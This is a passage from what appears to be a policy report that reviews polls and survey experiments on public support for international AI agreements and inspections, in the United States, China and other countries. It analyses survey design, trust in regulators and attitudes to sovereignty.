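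The survey had no control group that answered the question twice without hearing about China, so some of the change could come from repeating the question. In the results, a question about trusting China also appears between the first answer and the second, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the warning about Chinese leadership.

The sponsor, America's New Majority Project, makes its interest clear when it gives advice on using the data. It points out that the threat of Chinese leadership can soften support for restrictions, but concedes that only a minority still favors rapid development. A month later, TIME published an AI Policy Institute poll with nearly the opposite theme, reporting that a large majority of voters doubted the case for racing China without domestic regulation. The findings are compatible, because even after the warning about China, more respondents to the New Majority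 poll wanted limits than rapid development.

### How much does leading matter?

Pew Research Center, which does not campaign for policies, asked 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026 how important it was for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. According to *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 percent said extremely or very important, 34 percent said somewhat important, and 22 percent said not too important or not at all important. RAND's figure of 72 percent is much higher, but it counts everyone who rated leadership at 6 or higher out of 10, which probably includes many people who care only moderately.

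Fifty-four percent of Republicans said leading in AI was extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. The gap between age groups was wider, with 56 percent of people aged 65 and over giving one of those answers but only 26 percent of those under 30. A treaty that put the American lead at risk would probably meet the most resistance from older Republicans, at least if the lead were the main issue in the debate.

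Many Americans do not believe that their country leads China in AI. Thirty-six percent told Pew Research Center that China was more advanced, 12 percent said the United States was, 18 percent thought the two were about equal, and a third were unsure. Forty-three percent of Democrats put China ahead, compared with 30 percent of Republicans. People who think China is ahead might support an agreement because its limits would stop China from pulling further away, or they might oppose it for fear that the limits would make China's advantage permanent.

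When people rate each goal separately, human control of AI ranks well above competition with China. In a September 2026 poll sponsored by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said so about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Associated Press, 2026). Respondents did not have to choose between the goals, so the poll is weak evidence of what they would do if the two conflicted.

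Voters of both parties care more about rivalry when the question is about security. In June 2026, AIPI found that 71 percent put keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies, and preserving the country's strategic advantage, ahead of giving developers freedom to innovate, including 77 percent of Democrats and 74 percent of Republicans. Sixty-four percent supported limits on selling AI technology to China, Russia and other adversaries or sharing it with them, including 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats.

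### Competing and cooperating at once

In 2018, well before ChatGPT brought AI into everyday politics, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran a survey experiment testing messages about a race with China, which they describe in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. They told all respondents that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, then randomly assigned them to read one of three short news articles or none. One article quoted a national security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third also warned of war, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

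Respondents then judged two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. Cooperation could mean joint work between laboratories or common safety standards, but the second statement did not mention inspection.

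In 2018, Americans on average weakly agreed both with keeping up with China militarily and with cooperating with it. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, where −1 would mean that support for one always went with opposition to the other, so a person's answer to one question was almost no help in predicting their answer to the other. A senator who voted to spend more on military AI and also to ratify an AI treaty would not have contradicted public opinion at the time.

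Most of the messages had little effect. The exception was the article quoting Musk, which reduced agreement with military investment by an estimated 27 percent. That article mainly made an arms race less attractive, and Zhang and Dafoe report no comparable increase in support for cooperation. The article in favor of staying ahead had no clear effect, but the prompt had already mentioned an arms race to everybody, which may have reduced the article's effect.

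The experiment suggests that patriots and internationalists need not be on opposite sides of a debate about AI inspection. But it is eight years old. Respondents were judging a technology that few had used, and politicians in both parties have since had plenty of time to influence public opinion on competition with China.

### Distrust cuts both ways

Whether people expect China to cheat matters more for verification than whether they want to beat it. In the May 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, 74 percent of voters had "no trust" in the Chinese Communist Party to comply with possible international agreements to limit AI. Fourteen percent had some trust, 4 percent had a great deal and 9 percent did not know. Eighty-two percent of Republicans and 66 percent of Democrats had no trust. The figure was 89 percent among baby boomers and older voters but 30 percent in Generation Z, the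 youngest group.

The question probably overstated the most severe distrust. The choices were "a great deal", "somewhat" and "no trust", so a person with a little trust had no natural answer. The question also named the Communist Party, which likely provokes a stronger reaction than "China" or "the Chinese government". The poll was taken two and a half years ago, under an earlier president and before much of the recent progress in AI. Still, the true share would be below half only if the 74 percent figure were very far off.

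Opponents of an agreement can cite the 74 percent figure to argue that limits would bind only the United States, while supporters can cite it to argue for inspectors, since a country that fully trusted China would have little need to visit Chinese data centers. The question included no way to check compliance, so the 74 percent includes both people who would reject any agreement and people who would accept one that did not depend on China's word.

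Suppose, for illustration, that the 74 percent of voters who are distrustful would all reject an agreement without inspection. Support for it could then be at most 26 percent. If half of the distrustful voters changed their minds once inspectors could enter Chinese sites, the maximum would rise to 63 percent. If none of them believed that inspectors could catch a violation, it would stay at 26 percent. Voters' views on whether inspection would work may therefore matter as much as their views of China.

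Distrust of China also makes it harder for Americans to accept Chinese inspections in return. Someone who expects Beijing to break its promises may also expect its inspectors to spy. In a two-party agreement, the same voter could strongly want American inspectors in Chinese data centers and strongly oppose Chinese inspectors in American ones. RAND found that people more worried about Chinese leadership in AI leaned toward having the US government or private firms run it, which is weak evidence that voters would react this way. Chinese distrust of the United States raises the same problem for American inspections in China.

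### Inspectors at home in return for access abroad

No known survey has asked Americans whether they would admit Chinese inspectors in exchange for sending American inspectors to China, or separated the two effects of distrust. The 2024 Maryland survey proposed a treaty that made inspection mandatory for every member, but respondents judged the treaty as a whole.

The closest thing to a direct question about mutual inspection comes from a small pilot study, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*. Its 42 participants, drawn from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, estimated the chance that the United States and China would allow mutual inspections of their AI laboratories and data centers within the next 100 years. Before estimating, about half read a scenario in which a Chinese AI system was rapidly improving itself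 and China planned to give it control of the Chinese military. They then had to decide, as president, whether to order a strike.

The average estimate was 23 percent without the scenario and 28 percent with it. Estimates for three other kinds of cooperation, including a mutual pause in AI development, also rose by 6 to 9 points. With so few participants, the increase is suggestive at best, and forum readers are far from representative of voters. Participants were also making a forecast, so someone eager to accept inspectors could still have given a low number because they thought governments might never agree.

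A survey could measure consent more directly by showing randomly chosen groups different versions of the same US–China agreement: one with no inspections, one with inspections only at Chinese sites, and one with inspections at sites in both countries. The rise in support from the first version to the second would measure demand for inspection, and any fall from the second to the third would measure opposition to being inspected in return. Researchers could ask about trust in China beforehand and compare the two effects in people with high and low trust. They could also vary whether the inspectors in America worked for China or for an international body, since a voter might accept one and refuse the other.

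## What do people in other countries want, and which designs do they prefer?

In most countries studied, people slightly prefer international rules for AI to national ones. The exceptions are China and the United States, the two countries that an agreement to limit advanced AI would need most. People also tend to favor agreements with many members and some means of enforcement. Most of this evidence comes from two large experiments, neither of which mentioned inspectors.

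### How a conjoint experiment works

An ordinary poll usually asks about a whole proposal, so it can't show which parts people liked. In the Maryland surveys, for example, Americans judged a ban on autonomous weapons together with its inspection clause. A conjoint experiment shows people pairs of proposals with randomly varied features and asks them to choose one from each pair. Because the features are combined at random, if people choose proposals with a certain feature more often, the feature itself must appeal to them.

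Researchers often summarize the choices with a marginal mean, which is the share of proposals with a given feature that respondents chose. Suppose 100 people each choose one proposal for regulating AI from a pair. Of the 200 proposals, 100 would set international rules and 100 national ones. If people choose 52 of the international proposals and 48 of the national ones, the marginal means are 0.52 and 0.48, a gap of 4 percentage points.

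Respondents choose exactly one option from each pair, so the average is always 0.5, even if they dislike every option. A marginal mean of 0.52 therefore does not mean that 52 percent of people support international rules.

The gap also understates how often international rules win against national ones. When both proposals in a pair are international, one of them wins whatever people think of international rules. Suppose both proposals are international in 20 of the 100 pairs and both are national in another 20. The all-international pairs account for 20 of the 52 international wins. The other 32 come from the 60 pairs in which an international proposal faced a national one, so international rules won 53 percent of those contests.

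### International rules against national ones

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The polling company Dynata ran it online in December 2025, with at least 2,000 people in each country.

The proposals varied in their purpose (protecting people's safety or promoting innovation), who would write the rules (government authorities or technology firms) and the level of regulation. The introduction described national regulation as rules that each country sets for itself and international regulation as rules "agreed internationally by many countries". Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, after reading about the benefits and risks of each use.

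Across all seven countries, respondents preferred safety to innovation by 12.5 points. They preferred international to national regulation, and government to private rule-making, by 2.9 points each. Three in seven pairs matched on any given feature, so by the arithmetic above, respondents chose international over national rules about 53 percent of the time when the two were paired, and safety over innovation about 61 percent of the time.

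| Country | International over national | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | +7.0 | +14.2 | *−3.0* |
| India | +5.4 | *+3.0* | *+1.6* |
| Brazil | +4.6 | +9.3 | −2.6 |
| Germany | +4.2 | +21.0 | +5.7 |
| United Kingdom | +3.4 | +22.2 | +5.2 |
| United States | *+0.4* | +16.8 | +2.8 |
| China | −4.0 | *+1.3* | +10.5 |

The figures are gaps in percentage points, and those in italics are not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

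The American estimate is close to zero and fairly precise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to +1.7 points, so the study is unlikely to have missed a large preference in either direction. This fits the Fox News poll of May 2026, in which voters split almost evenly between coordinating regulation with other countries and acting alone. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that American policy, which emphasizes innovation, self-regulation and national flexibility, is out of line with what Americans want. Their figures support this on safety and, more weakly, on self-regulation, but not on national flexibility.

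Chinese respondents preferred national rules about as strongly as Germans preferred international ones. Lundgren and Tallberg link the Chinese and American results to the two countries' leading positions in AI. It is unclear how freely people in China answer such questions.

South Africans favored international rules most, but they would be little affected by inspection. Neither South Africa nor Brazil is among the top ten countries in the AI ranking that Lundgren and Tallberg use, so inspectors of the most advanced AI projects would spend most of their time elsewhere. People can more easily favor international authority when it will mainly apply to others. The results from Germany and Britain are better evidence of support for rules that would apply at home, because both countries are in the top ten and their respondents still leaned toward international rules.

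These preferences are mild everywhere. Respondents also rated each proposal on a scale from 1 to 7, and changing the level of regulation from national to international raised the average rating by only 0.06 points. Even the less popular options scored above the midpoint. Most people would apparently accept either level, so signing an international agreement would probably neither offend them nor win a government much support.

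The preference for international rules was largest for AI in warfare, at 5.0 points, compared with 2.2 points for the workplace and 1.6 points for policing. People may see more need for common rules where one country's decisions directly endanger another, which would help to explain why Americans so strongly supported a weapons treaty with UN inspection. In China, however, respondents strongly preferred national rules for warfare too.

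A treaty with inspectors would probably cover the training of the most advanced models, which was not one of the experiment's three topics. Such training resembles the warfare topic in that it could endanger people in other countries, but it resembles the workplace topic in that private companies do most of it. The experiment therefore gives only a rough idea of how people would choose.

Many respondents also seem to have started without a firm view on the level of regulation. The preference for international rules was 2.8 points stronger on the last topic a person saw than on the first. People may have warmed to international rules as they thought about them, or they may have begun to notice that feature only after several rounds.

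### Giving up some sovereignty

Before the experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked respondents whether their country should work with others to solve global problems "even if this reduces" its "national sovereignty". Agreement was relatively high in Brazil and India, while Americans' answers were spread more evenly across the scale.

Inspection clearly reduces sovereignty, because a government gives up part of its right to decide who enters a site. The question is therefore more relevant to inspection than most polling on AI. But it did not mention AI, and the phrase "work together" sounds much friendlier than admitting foreign officials to a data center.

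The answers predicted choices in the experiment. People who accepted a loss of sovereignty clearly preferred international AI rules, but those who rejected it showed almost no preference, although one might expect them to choose national rules. One possible reason is that rules "agreed" by many countries leave each government free to refuse. An inspector with a right of entry would be a more obvious intrusion, so the same people might react differently.

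Support for regulating AI also only weakly predicts willingness to accept a loss of sovereignty. The correlation between the two answers was 0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. A country where nearly everyone wants AI rules could still be deeply divided over foreign inspectors.

Surveys on world affairs in general are consistent with the more favorable AI results. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025) reports that 55 percent of people polled by Focaldata in 34 countries agreed that their country should cooperate on global challenges even if it meant compromising on national interests. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 68 percent agreed. However, compromising on national interests could mean paying more for a common project, which is easier to accept than foreign authority at home.

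Support for cooperation may also be growing. Global Nation's *At its darkest hour is internationalism back* (2026) uses Ipsos polling data and finds that agreement with three internationalist statements rose in 24 of 31 countries in 2026. Global Nation attributes the rise partly to a backlash against the American administration's conduct abroad, and hopes governments will use it to revive multilateral cooperation. If that explanation is right, people in these countries might become more willing to admit inspectors from an international body and less willing to admit American ones.

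### Who writes the agreement and who enforces it

The other large experiment tested what kind of international agreement people wanted, assuming there would be one. In *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv present early results from 45,135 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China. The survey company Respondi interviewed them online between June and August 2024. Respondents chose between two proposals at a time, with four features that varied at random.

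| Feature | Options |
|---|---|
| Participating countries, out of 195 | 40, 80, 120 or 160 |
| Who leads in writing the proposal | The UN, the EU, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together |
| Enforcement | None, domestic, multilateral or global |
| Focus | User data, job displacement, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons, or AI risk in general |

The number of member countries mattered most to respondents, who preferred agreements with more members. This suggests that a deal between only the United States and China would be less popular, although the experiment did not test agreements with fewer than 40 members. Respondents may consider a broad agreement fairer, or expect a narrow one to fail because dangerous work would move to countries outside it.

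The broad membership that people in these six countries prefer would also make a neutral inspectorate more likely, though they were not asked about one. In past arms control, two-party agreements nearly always relied on the parties' own inspectors, while larger agreements used international bodies about half the time.

Respondents in all six countries preferred the UN as the leading actor, but the alternatives were other governments and the EU. In the Chicago Council poll, which also offered researchers and the federal government as options, very few Americans wanted international organizations to have the main responsibility for regulating advanced technology. The two results are compatible because people can prefer the UN to China or the EU without wanting it to regulate AI in their own country. Leading also meant writing the proposal, and someone who trusts UN diplomats to draft a treaty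 might not want UN staff examining a company's computers.

The enforcement result is the most relevant to inspection. Gallego and colleagues conclude that there is strong support for some enforcement mechanisms. They had considered in advance that people might like strong enforcement because it makes an agreement more effective, or resist it because it takes away sovereignty.

That conclusion does not show how much sovereignty people would give up, because one of the options was domestic enforcement, under which a country's own officials could do all the checking. To judge support for international inspection, we would need to know how people rank domestic enforcement against multilateral or global enforcement, and the stated conclusions do not include that ranking.

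Even a preference for global enforcement would be indirect evidence of support for inspection. Enforcement means making a country keep its promises, for example through court rulings or trade sanctions, while inspection helps establish whether the country has broken them. An agreement could impose sanctions based on satellite images without sending anyone to a data center, or it could send inspectors who can only report what they find. Respondents saw only short labels, so each had to imagine what "global enforcement" would involve.

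People most often said they worried about autonomous weapons and job losses, but the most popular agreements were about user data. Gallego and colleagues suggest this may be because people expect governance to work better on privacy. The result is mixed for supporters of inspection. Data centers hold users' private information and an inspector might see some of it, so voters who want an agreement mainly to protect personal data could be hard to persuade to let foreign inspectors in.

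Neither experiment told respondents what the proposals would cost. *Preferences over AI Regulation*, a related study by Gallego and Kuo with 2024 data from the same six countries, tested arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulation and the alternatives to government action. In most policy areas, mentioning the costs of regulation reduced support more than any other argument. The study concerns regulation in general, but inspection can also cause delays and leaks of trade secrets, which opponents could easily point out. Preferences for international or enforceable rules would probably weaken somewhat in a real debate.

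### Whom people trust to regulate AI

More people trust their own government or the EU to regulate AI than trust the United States or China. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports Pew Research Center surveys in 25 countries of 28,333 people outside the United States and 3,605 Americans, conducted between January and April 2025. Pew asked how much people trusted each government, or the EU, to regulate the use of AI effectively. The table gives medians, the middle values when the countries are ranked by level of trust.

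| Regulator | A lot of or some trust | Not much or no trust |
|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

These figures suggest that people in other countries may be wary of agreements led by the United States and China. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, for example, would have the two countries lead a coalition whose members all accept monitoring. Citizens of the other members would be subject to an arrangement run by the two governments they trust less. They might still accept it if an international agency employed the inspectors, but Poushter and colleagues did not ask about any worldwide body.

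In Indonesia and South Africa, people are more likely to trust China than the United States to regulate AI. In 19 of the countries, younger adults trust China more than older adults do. People on the ideological right, and Europeans who support right-wing populist parties, are more trusting of the United States.

The EU is probably the closest existing equivalent to an international AI oversight body with real power, since it makes binding AI rules for its member states. Median trust in the EU was only slightly higher in the nine member states surveyed (54 percent) than in the other countries (48 percent). Among the member states, Germans and the Dutch trust it most, and the French, Greeks, Italians and Poles trust it least. Supporters of right-wing populist parties trust it less than other Europeans do. But the EU is an easy case for international authority, because its members have shared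 a parliament and courts for decades. They would be much less used to an arrangement that put Chinese officials in a German data center.

In India, 89 percent of people trust their own government to regulate AI, compared with 74 percent in Indonesia, 72 percent in Israel and 22 percent in Greece. Americans are almost evenly split, with 44 percent who trust their country to do so and 47 percent who distrust it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which compares several large surveys, also finds more trust in Southeast Asia than in Europe and North America.

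It is unclear whether this trust increases support for inspection. People who trust their government may see no need for outside inspectors, or they may support a treaty because their government does. People who distrust their government might welcome an outside check but doubt that their government could negotiate one. In the seven-country experiment, trust in government did not significantly predict whether a person wanted AI regulated at all.

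Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that the public expects both national and international regulation. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) describes a survey of 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States, in which respondents wanted government to decide when AI is safe. The conjoint experiment was therefore somewhat artificial in making respondents choose between the national and international levels. Inspection would need action at both levels, with a treaty to authorize it and national law to give inspectors access.

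### Pausing AI and keeping data at home

In 2026 the London consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. These included Brazil, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, but not China. GZERO Media (2026) reports that just over a third of respondents put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and geopolitical rivalry. Common fears included job losses, misuse by bad actors and loss of human control over advanced systems.

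Inspectors could help with the last two fears but could do very little about the first. That may limit how much the public cares about an inspection agreement, because jobs dominate much of the debate. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) found widespread pessimism about employment and economic inequality in Pew's newer survey of 37 countries.

Majorities in nearly every country in the Public First poll supported a pause on AI development, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*. A September 2026 poll in fewer countries found slightly weaker support. About half of respondents in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, the United States and France thought developers should pause work on more powerful systems to reduce the risks, according to *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian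 news report (Молотов, 2026).

Inspectors might have to verify a pause across countries, but people who support one may not have thought about verification. Their support may also be weaker than it looks. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* summarizes a survey of nine countries as showing demand for rules, not bans. Both findings can be true if people choose a pause over no control but choose rules when offered them, as Americans did in the AI Policy Institute's survey.

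The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that over three in four respondents to the Public First poll considered it important for their data to stay in their home country. Remote monitoring could go against this wish more than a visit would if it sent records from a data center to an agency abroad, even though it may look less intrusive. An inspector who examined the records on site and took away only a verdict would leave the data in the country. However, people do not always act on such preferences. Most of those who distrusted American AI models were still using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

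Public First also asked which countries' models people trusted. Net trust (trust minus distrust) was +22 for Japan, +16 for the United States and −8 for China, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce. The American lead over China resembles Pew's result on regulation, though trusting a country's models is different from trusting its officials.

In 11 of the 15 countries, including Britain, Canada and France, more people named China as the leader in AI than named the United States. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) lists the exceptions as Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States, where people still ranked the United States first. The Next Web describes "a clear majority" for China in each of the 11, but Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce reports only that at least 40 percent of people in Canada, Britain and France chose China, so it may have been the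 most common answer there without reaching a majority.

The American figures conflict with other polling. Public First found that 51 percent of Americans put their own country ahead and 24 percent put China ahead. In Pew's June 2026 survey of Americans, three times as many people put China ahead as put the United States ahead. Pew also let people answer that the two were about equal or that they were unsure, but that does not obviously explain why the order reversed. The evidence is therefore weak for claims about how voters would react to an agreement because they think their country is ahead or behind.

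### Britain

The British government wants to lead an international effort on AI, and the British public is mildly sympathetic. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Britons preferred international to national rules by 3.4 points (confidence interval about 0.5 to 6.2). They preferred safety to innovation by 22.2 points, the largest margin of the seven countries. Ministers could therefore expect a better reception for an agreement presented as a safety measure than for one presented as international cooperation for its own sake.

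National averages may make ratification look easier than it would be. *UK Compass*, based on a survey of 2,911 British adults, finds stronger views on national sovereignty in the constituencies that decide elections. These places also lean more toward Reform UK, the right-wing populist party. Their Members of Parliament have more reason than most to worry about foreign inspectors, and the Commons can delay a treaty or refuse to change domestic law. But some people who care about sovereignty want Britain to depend less on American technology, and they might welcome an agreement that let British officials inspect American companies.

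### India

Indians preferred international to national AI rules by 5.4 points in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. India was the only one of the seven countries where this gap was larger than the gaps for safety and for government authority. Agreement that cooperation can justify some loss of sovereignty was also relatively high in India. Together, these results suggest that the Indian public is open to international oversight.

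The Indian results warrant caution. Fifty-eight percent of respondents had higher education, and only 5 percent were in the lowest education group. Lundgren and Tallberg corrected for this with weights, counting some people as many as 17 times. As a result, the 2,060 respondents provide about as much statistical information as a few hundred equally weighted ones. More than half also failed an attention check, although restricting the full seven-country sample to attentive respondents made little difference to the results.

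Pew interviewed Indians face to face, which let it reach people who do not take online surveys. Fewer than half had heard or read even a little about AI. The 89 percent who trusted India to regulate AI must therefore include many people who knew almost nothing about it, and their answers probably reflect confidence in the government more than any view of AI policy. Poushter and colleagues also observe that trust in a foreign power to regulate AI closely follows people's general opinion of that power. If Indian voters had to judge an inspection treaty, many would probably follow their government's position.

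## What do people in China think, and how far can polls there be trusted?

In surveys, people in China are more relaxed about AI than Americans are. They trust their own government most to lead in governing AI, and a majority see the United States as a threat. They also say they would accept compromise within the United Nations. No known poll has asked them about admitting foreign inspectors to AI facilities, and people may not feel free to answer some of the most relevant questions honestly.

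### Trust in governments and the United Nations

*Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) compares parallel surveys in China and the United States. In both countries, people trusted their own government most and the rival government least, with the European Union, technology firms and research institutes in between. Li presented these results in a May 2025 talk, *Public Trust Toward Global AI Governance in Geopolitical Rivals*, so the surveys date from that month or earlier.

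The surveys measured trust in each actor to lead global efforts to govern AI, not to check whether others keep the rules. But people who rank a government last as a leader are unlikely to welcome its officials as inspectors. If China and the United States inspected each other, as parties to bilateral agreements usually have, each country would be admitting officials from the government its public trusts least.

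People who saw AI as good for society, or who supported international cooperation, trusted most actors more, including the rival government. Li suggests that stressing shared benefits may help narrow the gap. The association only weakly supports this idea, because people who are trusting by temperament would also rate everyone highly. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 experiment with Americans, messages about an AI arms race did little to increase support for cooperation with China.

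A neutral inspectorate would more likely come from the UN or a similar body than from any of the actors above. The best evidence on Chinese views of the UN is a telephone poll of 1,002 adults between 25 April and 16 June 2025, which Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues describe in *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership*. Seventy-seven percent agreed that China should be more willing to make decisions on global problems within the UN, even if it sometimes had to compromise, and 23 percent disagreed.

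This is encouraging for an international inspectorate, but compromise in the UN carries limited risk for a country with a veto on the Security Council. Sixty-eight percent of respondents considered China's participation very important for influencing global policies. They may have been endorsing an organization in which China has power, which does not show that they would accept an inspector whom Beijing could not turn away.

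A 2024 poll by Tsinghua University in Beijing produced a less favorable result by offering alternatives. Smeltz and colleagues report that when asked how China should address disagreements with other countries, 42 percent chose relying on its own strength, 33 percent chose multilateral institutions and international law, and 25 percent chose working with countries that support China. A challenge inspection would begin with such a disagreement, so the 33 percent may be a better guide than the 77 percent to how people would react to an inspection.

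### Rules are more popular than a pause

One of the few detailed Chinese polls on AI risk covers elite students. Nick Corvino and Boshen Li (2024) questioned 1,028 students at Peking and Tsinghua universities from 18 to 20 April 2024 for *Survey*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organization. They recruited participants through online platforms open only to current students and paid each a small sum.

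| Proposal or statement | Agree | Neutral or unsure | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause large-scale AI development worldwide for at least six months | 35% | 21% | 43% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 9% | 6% |
| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 26% | 14% | 61% |
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 12% | 7% |

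In comparable American polls from 2023, between 51 and 61 percent supported a pause. Those polls came soon after a widely reported open letter calling for a pause, and Corvino and Li note that the subject was probably less fresh in students' minds a year later. The question also included no means of enforcing the pause.

Corvino and Li also describe a survey of a separate Chinese sample by the Center for Long-Term AI, a research organization in Beijing, that found a similar pattern. About 27 percent supported a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 6 percent supported a six-month pause in all research on large models. But 91 percent wanted an ethics, safety and governance framework to be mandatory for every large model used in social services. An international agreement that set conditions for AI development might therefore appeal to far more people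 in China than one that stopped it.

The students' answers on cooperation come closest to the subject of an international agreement, but they reflect what the students think safety requires. A student could consider cooperation with the United States essential and still object to American inspectors. The survey had no question about inspection or an international institution. Its respondents may be influential one day, but Corvino and Li warn against treating them as representative of the country.

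A much larger survey suggests that most people in China accept international rules for AI, but as a second choice. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) covers 47 countries, and in each of them, including China, at least 60 percent of respondents agreed that international law and regulation should govern AI. Respondents could endorse several kinds of regulation, and international law was the most popular in most countries. The separate summary for China, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), instead emphasizes government oversight, an independent regulator and regulation shared with industry. This fits Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, in which Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

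In China, 69 percent of respondents also considered current AI safeguards sufficient, compared with 43 percent across all 47 countries. Nearly half knew of laws or policies on AI in their country, the highest share of any country surveyed. People who believe their own government already controls AI adequately may see less need for outside inspectors.

People in China also worry less about the dangers of AI. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) reports that 13 percent of Chinese Generation Z respondents called those dangers "very serious", compared with 40 percent of their American counterparts. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) surveyed 2,000 adults online in July and September 2025 about 17 possible threats to China, including AI. The table gives the share who rated each threat high or very high, as published in *Chinese Outlook on International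 Security* (2025).

| Possible threat to China | High or very high |
|---|---|
| Strategic competition with the United States | 60% |
| Technological blockade and decoupling | 44% |
| AI in the nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 34% |
| Uncontrolled general or superintelligent AI | 30% |

Uncontrolled AI ranked thirteenth of the 17 threats by average score, and AI in the nuclear, chemical and biological fields ranked seventh. Inspection might therefore win more support if it were presented as a way to keep AI out of weapons in those fields than as protection against loss of control. More people worried about a technological blockade than about either AI threat. Limits on computing power could remind them of American restrictions on chip exports, especially if Washington proposed the limits.

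Chinese optimism about AI may conceal some anxiety. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* traces this outlook partly to the 1990s, when tens of millions of state workers lost their jobs in economic reforms and people learned to catch each new trend or be left behind. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. Someone with this outlook might call AI beneficial because they see no choice but to adopt it. They might then welcome a limit that applied equally to everyone, provided they believed others were complying. But the argument is based on social history, and the polls do not separate enthusiasm from fear of missing out.

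### The United States as threat and partner

Most people in China see the United States as a threat, yet many also see common interests in the areas where the two countries compete. *Threat and Opportunity* describes two online surveys that the Carter Center, an American nonprofit, ran with Emory University. The main survey covered 2,506 adults and ran from 27 October 2025 to 1 January 2026. In it, 73 percent agreed that the United States threatens China's national security, and 14 percent disagreed. Those who saw a threat mostly had Taiwan and economic power in mind.

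In a pilot survey the previous summer, 61 percent saw a threat. The researchers used the pilot to refine the wording of their questions, so some of the 12-point increase may not reflect a change in opinion.

Respondents also identified areas of common interest between the two countries. Seventy-five percent chose international economics and trade, 71 percent global security, 68 percent technological innovation, 53 percent public health and only 29 percent education. An agreement on advanced AI would concern both security and technology, where about seven in ten respondents see some common interest, but seeing a common interest is much weaker than consenting to inspection.

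Tsinghua University's CISS asked a similar question about how much room there was for cooperation. Trade again came first, with an average of 3.31 out of 5, followed by people-to-people exchanges, international security and technological innovation. But 79 percent of respondents thought the United States was trying to contain China's development, and an American proposal for inspections would have to overcome that suspicion.

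CISS's 2024 survey found that antipathy toward the United States was directed mainly at its government, not at ordinary Americans. In 2025, respondents gave the US government an average of 2.07 out of 5. This suggests that the Chinese public would prefer inspectors employed by an international agency, even if some were American citizens, to officials sent by Washington.

Reciprocity might also make inspection easier to accept. A survey by Carter Center and Emory researchers found that the Chinese public wants the United States to treat China as an equal, according to The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war*. Forty percent wanted Beijing to answer American visa restrictions with restrictions of its own, more than chose any other response. People who think this way might accept American inspectors if Chinese inspectors had the same rights in the United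 States, and resent any arrangement that gave the Americans more.

### Who answers, and what pollsters can ask

Most of these surveys recruited people online, which tends to leave out older, rural and less educated people. In CISS's 2023 survey, 186 of the 2,661 respondents (7 percent) were over 60, while people aged 60 and over made up almost 19 percent of China's population in the 2020 census. Respondents in the University of Melbourne and KPMG sample also seem unusually familiar with AI. More than 90 percent of the employees among them used AI at work, and well over half of all respondents had some training in AI or a related field.

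The Carter Center and Emory set quotas for age, sex and region, but quotas do not make the people who join online panels typical of their groups. The telephone poll that Smeltz and colleagues describe is stronger in this respect because interviewers called randomly selected mobile numbers. But its margin of error is about 4 points, and it did not ask about AI.

Official limits also affect what researchers can learn. The Star reports that polling in China is often restricted or banned, and that the Carter Center and Emory were careful not to ask about domestic policy in their survey. The telephone poll also covered only foreign affairs. Inspection would be an awkward subject because it involves both a treaty with other countries and the government's control over sites at home. The lack of a direct question about it may therefore reflect caution as well as a lack of interest.

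Some specialists are more positive about Chinese polling. An article in American Affairs argues that survey research on China can rival any country's in sampling, questionnaire design and quality control. Its evidence comes largely from major academic surveys that select households by location, a method the AI polls above did not use.

### How researchers detect self-censorship

People may also hide their opinions from pollsters. Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many do so, since it lets respondents express a sensitive view without revealing that they personally hold it.

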